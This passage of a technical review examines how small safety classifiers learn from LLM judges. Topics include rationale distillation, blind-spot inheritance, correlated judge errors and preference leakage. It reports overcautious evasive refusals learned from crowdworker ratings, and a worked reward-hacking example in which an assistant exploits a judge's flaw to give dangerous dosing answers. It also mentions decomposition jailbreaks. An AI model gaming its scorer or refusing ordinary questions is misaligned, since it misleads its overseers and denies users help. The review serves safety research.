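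Sreedhar and colleagues found a smaller difference on standard safety tests, where a student trained on reasoning had an F1 of 0.841 and one trained on labels alone had 0.832. The gap was wider on custom policies, at 0.878 against 0.845. A student trained half on reasoning and half on plain labels scored 0.847 on the standard tests when it gave only a label, higher than the label-only student. This suggests that training on rationales improved the model even when it wrote no reasoning.

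A one-point difference may be luck, because two training runs on the same data can produce students that differ by more than that. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026), Alderete, Betageri and colleagues repeated most of their training runs 15 times with different random seeds. They used 29,095 prompts with human labels and students of about 400 million parameters. They gave each label to Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, which wrote a one-sentence reason for it. They trained the students to give the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not affect the verdict at inference.

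The students were trained with either full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional parameters, here about 8 million. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on safe prompts and on unsafe ones. Adding the reason raised balanced accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7% with LoRA. With full fine-tuning, it rose from 81.3% to 82.6%, a gain too small to separate clearly from chance.

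To find out what caused the gain under LoRA, Alderete and colleagues replaced the reasons with other text:

| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy | Harmless but harmful-looking prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| A reason written for another prompt, with any label | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
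| The reason written for this prompt | 82.7% | 29.1% |

A fixed sentence of similar length added nothing, so longer output alone does not help. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept about 60% of the gain. The rest depended on the reason fitting its prompt. Why mismatched reasons help is still unclear. Alderete and colleagues raise the possibility that the student learns a fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and then gets nothing more from it, whereas it can keep learning from varied reasons.

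The four-point gain might be smaller with better training settings. The label-only student scored 1.7 points higher when the researchers halved its learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment during training. They did not try the lower rate on the student trained with reasons.

The experiment also shows how a student can beat its teacher on one test and fall far behind on others. In the table below, Ministral 3 classifies prompts without any training on the labels, and the student is the LoRA version that learned its reasons:

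| Test | Student, 400 million parameters | Ministral 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, prompts from the training collection | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| Balanced accuracy, artificial jailbreaks and plain prompts | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Balanced accuracy, real user prompts | 84.5% | 80.2% |
| Harmless but harmful-looking prompts flagged | 29.1% | 2.6% |

A student that flags 29% of harmless questions about alarming subjects would probably block many worried relatives' questions about sleeping tablets. The training data, which included 3,363 unsafe prompts twice, may have contributed. A stricter cut-off would not have solved the problem for the students that output a score, because they ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones less reliably than Ministral 3 did on these unfamiliar sets. At cut-offs that caught as many unsafe prompts as Ministral 3, these students flagged at least 11 times as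 many harmless but alarming prompts as it did.

### How many labels a student needs

Sreedhar and colleagues trained students on random subsets of their reasoning data, with four different subsets of each size. Average F1 on the safety tests rose quickly and then levelled off:

| Training examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 |
| Full training set | 0.841 |

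The number of passes through the data also matters. Every student in the table made the same number of passes, so the one with 500 examples had far less training in total. A student that made 50 passes through 500 examples reached 0.828.

They conclude that reasoning makes training more efficient. Their main results compare the student trained on 5,000 examples to a label-only student trained on the full set, so they don't show how well 5,000 plain labels would have worked. If anything, ThinkGuard's results suggest the opposite, since Wen and colleagues describe the critiques as giving only a slight lead with 3,000 or 6,000 examples and a larger one beyond 9,000.

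Other students kept improving with more data. Sai and colleagues trained on GuardReasoner's examples and found that increasing them from 30,000 to 127,000 raised F1 by 1.1 points on prompts but only 0.2 on answers. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, the largest student's F1 on prompts rose from 77.8 with 100,358 examples to 80.2 with 116,746. The dataset sizes imply that the second set replaced one of the source datasets with a larger one, so the different material may have mattered more than the increase in examples.

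If 5,000 examples are enough for common kinds of harm, experts could check every label before training, which is impractical with 800,000. But a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of the data would appear only about five times in a random set of 5,000, probably too few for the student to learn it. A developer could add more of these rare requests and still have a set small enough to check by hand.

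Developers may also want to concentrate training on difficult items. Sreedhar and colleagues had a trained student label each item four times, and it labeled 85% of the items correctly every time. They then continued training with extra copies of the items it had labeled correctly two or three times, which raised F1 by about half a point. Reinforcement learning on the difficult items helped on some tests but lowered the overall score.

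### Students that learn from a panel of judges

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026), a study from PricewaterhouseCoopers, directly tested judge-made labels by training encoders on them. Encoders are models that read a whole text at once and output a label instead of writing text. The ones in the study had 150 million and 400 million parameters. Seven judges voted on 563,216 answers from 16 chatbots, and the majority verdict became the training label. The judges agreed poorly, scoring 0.23 on a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

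The researchers tested the students on 42,899 answers from two other collections, with labels inherited from those collections:

| Labeller | F1 | Recall | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | 0.767 | 79.2% | 5.1% |
| SorryBench judge | 0.706 | 88.8% | 7.3% |
| JailbreakBench judge | 0.615 | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Student, 150 million parameters | 0.547 | 57.8% | 4.8% |
| Student, 400 million parameters | 0.449 | 85.4% | 13.4% |
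| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 34.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude judge | 0.319 | 99.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.309 | 44.7% | 9.1% |
| StrongReject judge | 0.289 | 90.0% | 25.1% |

Both students scored higher than four of the seven judges whose votes labeled their training data, and lower than the other three. The smaller student flagged about as many answers as the best judge, while two of the judges flagged about a quarter of all answers. Taking the majority vote probably tempered those extremes. The published scores do not include the majority vote, so readers cannot compare the students' scores with that of their training labels.

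The larger student caught more harmful answers but raised many more false alarms. Its advantage was greatest against decomposition, an attack that splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and then asks the chatbot to combine its answers. The smaller student missed 50.6% of harmful answers obtained this way, compared with 11.6% for the larger one. Both students received only the final exchange, without the earlier questions.

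The test labels are doubtful. Jeon and colleagues explain that the labels describe the original prompts and that nobody labelled the chatbots' answers separately. Yet the published precision and recall imply that only about 5% of the items were labelled harmful, which is hard to reconcile with prompt labels from two collections of mostly harmful requests. Two of the three top-ranked judges also follow the scoring rules of the collections that supplied the labels, which may give them an advantage. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well any of these models recognises harmful answers.

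The students scored much higher, with F1 between 0.80 and 0.90, on items where the judges largely agreed. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy labels held the students back. But items that nearly all judges label alike are probably easier for the students too.

The time saving is more certain. On the same hardware, the smaller student took 3.6 milliseconds to check an item and Llama Guard 4 took 718. Encoders of this size can also run without specialised chips. Jeon and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter and sending difficult cases to a larger judge.

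### Reasoning without writing it out

Sai and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of rationales without the delay of writing them. Their model, CoLaGuard, replaces the written reasoning with a fixed number of internal steps. At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. Normally the model picks a token and takes it as the next input, but in these steps CoLaGuard feeds a version of the hidden state back in instead.

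The training starts with a student that writes GuardReasoner's rationales in full. The researchers then replace the first written step of each rationale with a hidden step and train for one pass through the data. They repeat this for the second step and so on, up to six steps. A final stage removes any remaining written reasoning. The training loss covers only the remaining text and the labels, so the hidden steps can contain anything that helps predict what follows.

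Language models normally read tokens, and a raw hidden state is an unfamiliar input. CoLaGuard therefore mixes it with an average of the tokens the model would be likely to write next:

next input = 0.6 × hidden state + 0.4 × average of likely tokens

In the 8-billion-parameter version, a small trained component then converts the result into a form the model can use. Removing the mixing lowered the average F1 across the test sets from 83.8 to 81.8.

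With 8 billion parameters, CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner both scored 83.8, but CoLaGuard took 0.34 seconds per query instead of 4.4. When the researchers removed all six hidden steps from the finished model, its score fell to 80.9. The steps therefore contribute something, but the score may have fallen only because the model was trained to use them. A student trained on the same labels without rationales might do equally well. The study didn't include one, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning was worth compressing.

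CoLaGuard also omits the written explanation. Sai and colleagues warn that it may inherit biases and gaps from its training rationales, and that these may be harder to detect without written reasoning. A developer can still read the judge's rationales before training, but afterward can find out what the student has learned only by testing its labels.

### When the assistant learns to please the scorer

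If a guard model is trained on fixed labels and the judge mislabelled 1% of the items, the share of wrong labels stays at 1% throughout training. In reinforcement learning, however, the assistant keeps writing new answers and learns to repeat the ones that score well, so a kind of answer that the scorer overrates becomes more common even if it is rare at first.

Developers often limit this effect by penalising the assistant for moving too far from its starting point. If r(a) is the score of answer a and β the strength of the penalty, ideal training gives each answer a probability proportional to

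P₀(a | x) × exp(r(a) / β)

where P₀(a | x) is its probability before training. Suppose that 1% of the assistant's answers to the tablet question begin with a long apology and then name a dangerous dose. The judge is swayed by the apology and gives these answers 0.95, while all the others get 0.60. After training, their share depends on the penalty:

| Penalty strength β | Share of answers with an apology and a dangerous dose |
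|---|---|
| Before training | 1% |
| 0.2 | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 92% |

The judge makes the same mistake in every row, and a weaker penalty lets the assistant exploit it more. An audit of the judge on the original answers would have found the mistake in only 1% of them.

The scorer in these experiments is often a reward model trained on the judge's fixed labels, which adds another source of error. As Lee and colleagues explain, the reward model learns from answers the assistant gave before training. Its scores become less reliable as the assistant changes and gives answers less like those examples. Developers can periodically collect new labels and retrain the reward model, but this is slow.

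Lee and colleagues also tested a live judge, which directly scores each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is based on the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. When the judges were the same size, people preferred summaries from an assistant trained this way 60% of the time over those from an assistant trained with a reward model. They tested the live judge on summaries and helpfulness but not on harmlessness. A live judge avoids outdated scores, but the assistant can still exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently.

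Human raters can cause the same problem. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and the assistant trained on their ratings often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The raters had probably meant to reward caution about particular requests, but the assistant learned to be evasive about much more.

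The scorer's own ratings can't reveal this kind of failure, because they rise whether the answers improve or exploit its mistakes. In the example above, the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.92 as the model shifts to the dangerous answers. Lee and colleagues had people rate the final answers, which is a much better check. A developer who can't do that for every version could have people read a sample of the highest-scoring answers during training, where an exploited mistake will show up first.

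## Do students inherit the judge's blind spots?

Students probably inherit a judge's blind spot if the training data contains many examples of it and the student can tell these examples from others. Theory predicts this, and classifiers trained on biased human labels have behaved this way. But very few experiments have tested whether a student inherits a known blind spot from a safety judge, so nobody can say how much of a blind spot a typical student inherits.

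A student can inherit its judge's blind spot in three ways. One is through a gap in the judge's knowledge or in the policy. If someone asks the tablet question using a slang name that the judge doesn't recognise, or if the policy mentions harm to the user but not to the grandmother, the judge may label all such messages safe, and the student then learns that they are safe. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of research on detecting online abuse, cites work in which model labellers' biases ran in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. This supports the worry that a student will learn these errors instead of averaging them out.

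A student can also share a blind spot with the judge because the two models had similar training. If both were trained on very little Swahili, the student might miss a threat in Swahili whether or not it was trained on the judge's labels. The labels don't correct this error, because the judge would probably miss the threat too.

The judge may also favor answers for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a style similar to its own. A student trained on its labels may then pick up that style.

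In all three cases the student fails where the judge fails, but the remedies differ. A developer can close a gap by rewriting the policy or correcting the labels. Replacing the judge removes its individual preferences, but not errors that the replacement also makes.

### Following a known gap into the student

The clearest precedent comes from classifiers trained on human labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets correlated with features of African American English. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. Labellers called fewer of the dialect's tweets offensive when they were told which dialect a tweet was probably in, so part of the problem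 lay in the labelling. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five.

A student can also inherit blind spots from the choice of training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual guard model that, in early tests, missed harmful prompts far more often in translation than in English. Adding translations of only the harmful prompts taught the model to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and it confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Balancing safe and unsafe examples within each language fixed both problems. A judge that mislabelled harmless Chinese messages could teach a student the same false rule, but this experiment didn't test that, because it changed the mix of examples and not the judge.

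The closest thing to a direct test is *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama Guard 3 to label its training prompts. The team knew that this judge often failed to flag personal data, even in 1,711 artificial prompts written to contain it, and that it labelled some prompts safe in two collections that consist entirely of harmful requests. They corrected the labels on the 1,711 prompts. In the two harmful collections, they relabelled about 150 prompts and dropped 90.

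They then trained a very small student with and without these corrections. Its F1, averaged over the categories, was 0.422 with them and 0.443 without. Its recall on unsafe prompts was 48.7% with them and 47.8% without. The team trained each version only once and treats both differences as noise. The corrections affected only about 2% of the training data, so an overall score would barely change even if the student had copied the gap completely. The team reports a separate score for self-harm but not for personal data, where a copied gap would be easiest to see.

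The students did turn out to be weak in the same categories as the judge. This table gives F1 on a test set that the judge had not labelled:

| Category | Judge, 8 billion parameters | Student, 500 million | Student, 66 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
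| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Sensitive information | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Illicit acts | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

Inheritance could produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect that the definitions of the weak categories caused the poor results, in which case a student trained on human labels might have done just as badly. The team also took its test labels from other collections and converted their categories to its own, and nobody measured how well the converted labels match human judgement.

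Training on a safer model's answers doesn't guarantee a safer student. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that students could become less safe after learning from such a model's refusals in several languages. Inherited weaknesses are only one of the causes they propose.

### What a direct test would need

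The main difficulty is to separate a gap that the labels taught from one that the student already had. A researcher could start with a judge that misses nearly all harmful requests presented as fiction and train three copies of the same student. One would learn from the judge's labels. For another, the researcher would leave the fictional requests out of the training data. The last would learn from labels that people had corrected. The results below are invented, but they show how to tell the two explanations apart:

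| Training data | Recall on fictional requests if the labels taught the gap | Recall if the student already had it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels | 5% | 5% |
| Fictional requests left out | 70% | 5% |
| Corrected labels | 90% | 90% |

The middle row is decisive because the student there has seen no labels for fictional requests. If it still recognises them, the judge's labels must have suppressed an ability the student already had.

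The researcher would also need gold labels from people for the test items. About 100 fictional requests would usually be enough to distinguish 40% recall from 60%. Each version needs several training runs to account for random variation between runs. A further version with the same number of wrong labels, placed at random, would show whether the pattern of errors matters or only their number.

*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) mixed biased text written by a model into training data at five ratios and measured the effects on ten tasks, with a focus on gender and cultural bias. A similar safety experiment could vary the labels instead of the text, setting the judge's error rate on fictional requests at 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%, for example. Menon and colleagues' theory predicts that a student with enough data will switch from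 flagging these requests to passing them when the error rate reaches about 50%. A real student might switch earlier or later, depending on what it had learned before.

### How often models make the same mistake

Shared errors have received much more study, though mostly outside safety. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. They took each pair of models, looked only at questions that both got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

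| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on HELM. Such agreement was also more common when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 5 points on HuggingFace and about 13.5 on HELM. The HELM increase was six times the effect of sharing a developer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

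Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which also takes account of how confident each model is. Its form resembles that of Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each item, the measure multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each answer, then adds up the products to get the observed agreement. If one model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, their agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The measure uses the average over all items.

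Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Two judges that each mislabel 10% of items would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 90.5%, like the judges in the theory section that shared half their errors, CAPA is (0.905 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.47. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies. When there are more than two possible answers, models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

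Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain most of the trend. Errors in the answer keys may explain some of it, because accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Both studies used general knowledge and reasoning questions, so they can't show how fast safety errors converge.

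In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the student gained more when its mistakes differed more from its teacher's, even after the researchers accounted for the gap in accuracy between the two. On questions that the teacher got wrong but that the student could have learned to answer from correct labels, the trained student was still right 71.9% of the time. This figure averages over all kinds of mistakes, so the student may have copied its teacher almost every time on some narrower topics.

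A safety label usually has only two values, so two judges that are both wrong about an item always give the same wrong label. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two judges miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the unsafe items, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

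share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Better models can share fewer mistakes and still catch a smaller fraction of each other's. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of unsafe items, and their misses have a correlation of 0.2. They both miss the same 7.2% of items, so the second judge catches 64% of the first one's misses. If two better judges each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, they both miss the same 2.6%, but the second judge catches just under half of the first one's misses.

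### When the judge also marks the student

If the judge that labelled the training data also scores the student, the results can hide the judge's blind spots. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and its only errors are 100 harmful requests presented as fiction, which it calls safe. One student copies the judge exactly. Another differs only in flagging the fictional requests, because it learned from other text that they are harmful. Scored by the judge on these conversations, the first student gets 100% and the second gets 99%, even though the second labels every conversation correctly.

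| Student | F1 against gold labels | F1 against the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the fictional requests | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Flags the fictional requests | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The better student raises 100 false alarms when scored against the judge's labels. A developer who relied on this score would choose the student that lets harmful requests through.

Testing with a different judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. If the second judge recognises 40 of the 100 fictional requests as unsafe, it counts 940 unsafe conversations instead of 1,000. The first student flags 900 of them, so its recall appears to be 95.7% when it is really 90%.

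Kim and colleagues measured a similar distortion when they used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In safety training, the student is usually smaller and weaker than the judge, so a related judge will probably overrate it.

Goel and colleagues found the same kind of favouritism when judges marked free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

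### When a judge favours its own kind

Some of this favouritism concerns style more than knowledge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and each ranked all eight answers. Every judge favoured its own answers, including judges whose answers ranked among the weakest. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

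Judges also favour text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose between answers that other models had written, and collected 9,312 verdicts. They compared the support each family's answers got from its own judge with the support they got from the other three. This comparison was needed because the Qwen family wrote the best answers, so a Qwen judge could choose them often without being biased. All four families' answers got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama and up to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7.

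The family effect is probably due to familiarity. The judges gave each token in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity caused it. A developer who uses a Gemma judge to choose between a Gemma answer and a Llama answer could therefore get a preference label that partly reflects which model wrote each answer.

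*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) disputes how much of judges' measured favouritism is a preference for their own text. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer from any model, including itself. The study compared how judges treated their own answers with how they treated answers from equally capable models. On the mathematics test MATH500, nearly 99% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. On MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, 7 of the 11 models still clearly preferred their own answers. A wrong label does the student the same damage whether it comes from self-preference or from the judge's inability to solve the problem, but replacing the judge with an equally uninformed one fixes only the self-preference.

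Nearly all judges can also share a preference. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people chose a reasoning model's story in 55.2% of comparisons, while a panel of five language models chose it in 98.3% (59 of 60). All five judges favored the reasoning model's stories.

### How a judge's taste reaches the student

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can pick up features that a related judge later rewards. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small student on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

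The researchers measured how much better each student did with its own teacher as judge than with a rival's teacher. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50%, and its own teacher's figure is 20% above that. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students in a pair. For Mistral 7B students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

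| Relation of judge to teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In these experiments the students learned from full answers, which contain much of their author's style. A judge that only labels data gives the student much less to copy. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the student learned through DPO from the judge's choices between pairs of answers, which is the setup closest to safety labelling. The effect was also small or absent for the pairing of GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, where the score was −0.1% with one type of student and 1.7% with another.

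Style and formatting seem to account for much of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pairing fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time. In the model families tested at several sizes, the smallest students showed the most leakage. This could matter for guard models that learn to write rationales, because they are small and copy hundreds of words of the judge's prose for each label. If the same judge then scores those rationales, it may rate them higher because they resemble its own writing.

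Li and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the bias, using comparisons that people had labelled. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured a related student than it wrongly favoured the other model. This gap was initially 17.8 points. Having the judge reason first reduced it only to 15.6, and paraphrasing the answers did not help. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

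A judge's preference may reach a student even when the labelled text has no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, March 2026) reported that a judge's unrelated preference had reached a small student through preference labels alone, though the effect was uneven across the preferences tested. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) found that a judge's scores could have the same effect. Small effects were detected in 17 of 48 settings, but none under judges from another model family. Both studies used small models, so it is unknown how much of this happens in ordinary safety training.

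### Whether a judge from another family helps

The evidence favours using a judge from a different family than the student, or than the model that will score the student, to limit preference leakage. The evidence that this also reduces shared errors is much weaker. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 models from five families could identify true statements, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

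The formula for shared misses explains why such a drop in correlation achieves so little. Suppose a judge misses 100 of 1,000 unsafe items, and a developer wants a second model to find them:

| Second model | Its own misses | Error correlation | Items both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 43 |

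Using a second model from a different family saves nine items, but that benefit disappears if the second model is five points less accurate. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair, so the choice of model matters far more than the company that made it.

Kohli's panel of nine judges included models from seven families but was worth about two independent votes. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.9 votes. When the nine judges reasoned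 step by step, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Reasoning judges may therefore need more outside checking than their varied explanations suggest.

Unanimous verdicts can be wrong surprisingly often for the same reason. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges would have made almost no unanimous mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in another. These shared failures were far more common than the correlations between pairs had predicted, even when the study kept only one model per company. A developer who measures only the similarity between pairs of judges may therefore underestimate how often all the judges fail together.

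Adding judges can produce worse labels than using the best judge alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

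There is some evidence that particular models err independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Yet these two families had the most similar errors in Kohli's study. On the 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), their errors had a correlation of 0.74, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The studies used different model versions and measured error differently, but the results vary so widely that a developer can't infer from two judges' independence on another task that they will be independent on safety labels.

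Developers can catch some shared errors without gold labels by asking each judge whether a message breaks a rule and, separately, whether it complies with the rule. A judge that answers "yes" to both questions must be wrong once, and if two judges do so, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues used this method on pairs of opposite statements. Depending on the dataset, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, the models were wrong but consistent. A judge with a blind spot for fiction would also be consistently wrong, calling the request compliant both times.

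Gold labels allow a more direct check. Suppose people collect 300 unsafe items of the kind the developer is worried about, and two judges each miss 30. If the judges' errors were independent, both would miss about three items. If the errors had a correlation of 0.26, both would miss about ten. The developer can read those ten to see what they have in common, and have people label more items like them before training the student.

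## What developers report from systems in use

OpenAI and Anthropic both use large models to judge content in live products, and Anthropic uses a stronger model's assessments to train Claude to flag misuse. Most of their published figures measure the judge's agreement with the company's own experts or with another of its models. Outsiders can repeat only a few of these tests, and agreement figures can't measure how much harmful content got past every check.

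### OpenAI's internal judge and its open version

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train Safety Reasoner, its internal judge, to label items under a policy, rewarding it when its labels matched human experts' correct judgements. If the experts all misread a rule in the same way, the judge probably learned to misread it too.

When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with a stricter policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks. Safety Reasoner can apply the revised policy sooner than OpenAI could retrain a classifier. However, safety reasoning uses a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches.

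OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares Safety Reasoner with gpt-oss-safeguard, the pair of open models built on the same approach. In the hardest test, the prompt contained several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model's labels matched the gold labels under all of them. The other two tests used public datasets, with F1 out of 100:

| Model | Items with every label right | F1, OpenAI's moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
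|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before safety training as a judge | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before safety training as a judge | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

A judge can score only 52.2% while making few errors on each policy, because every label on an item has to be right. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per item. If there were ten, and errors on them were independent, a judge that was right 93.7% of the time on each policy would get all ten right on 52.2% of items. On the same assumptions, training the 120b model as a judge raised its accuracy on each policy from about 89% to 93%. That is similar to the gain of 2.5 to 4 points on the public sets, even though the gain in the first column is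 almost 14 points.

Anyone can download the two gpt-oss-safeguard models and run them on the public datasets. Outsiders can't exactly repeat OpenAI's test on the moderation set, because it used internal policies, and they have no access to Safety Reasoner or the test with several policies. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, but it gives no figures and doesn't state whether people or models produced those labels. Because the models are open, a researcher could test this claim by training a small classifier on one policy and comparing it with gpt-oss-safeguard on the same gold labels.

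### A small classifier first, a large judge second

Small classifiers select items for Safety Reasoner, and OpenAI tunes them for high recall in areas such as biology and self-harm. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in the newer version of its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that is more accurate but uses more compute. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

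Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are unsafe. The small classifier has a recall of 95% and the large judge 90%, each wrongly flags 5% of safe messages, and their errors are independent:

| | Unsafe messages caught | False alarms | Messages the large judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge alone | 900 | 49,950 | 1,000,000 |
| Small classifier first | 855 | about 2,500 | 50,900 |

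The two-step system cuts the large judge's work by 95% and loses 45 unsafe messages. It also removes most of the false alarms, though it would remove fewer if both models wrongly flagged the same harmless messages.

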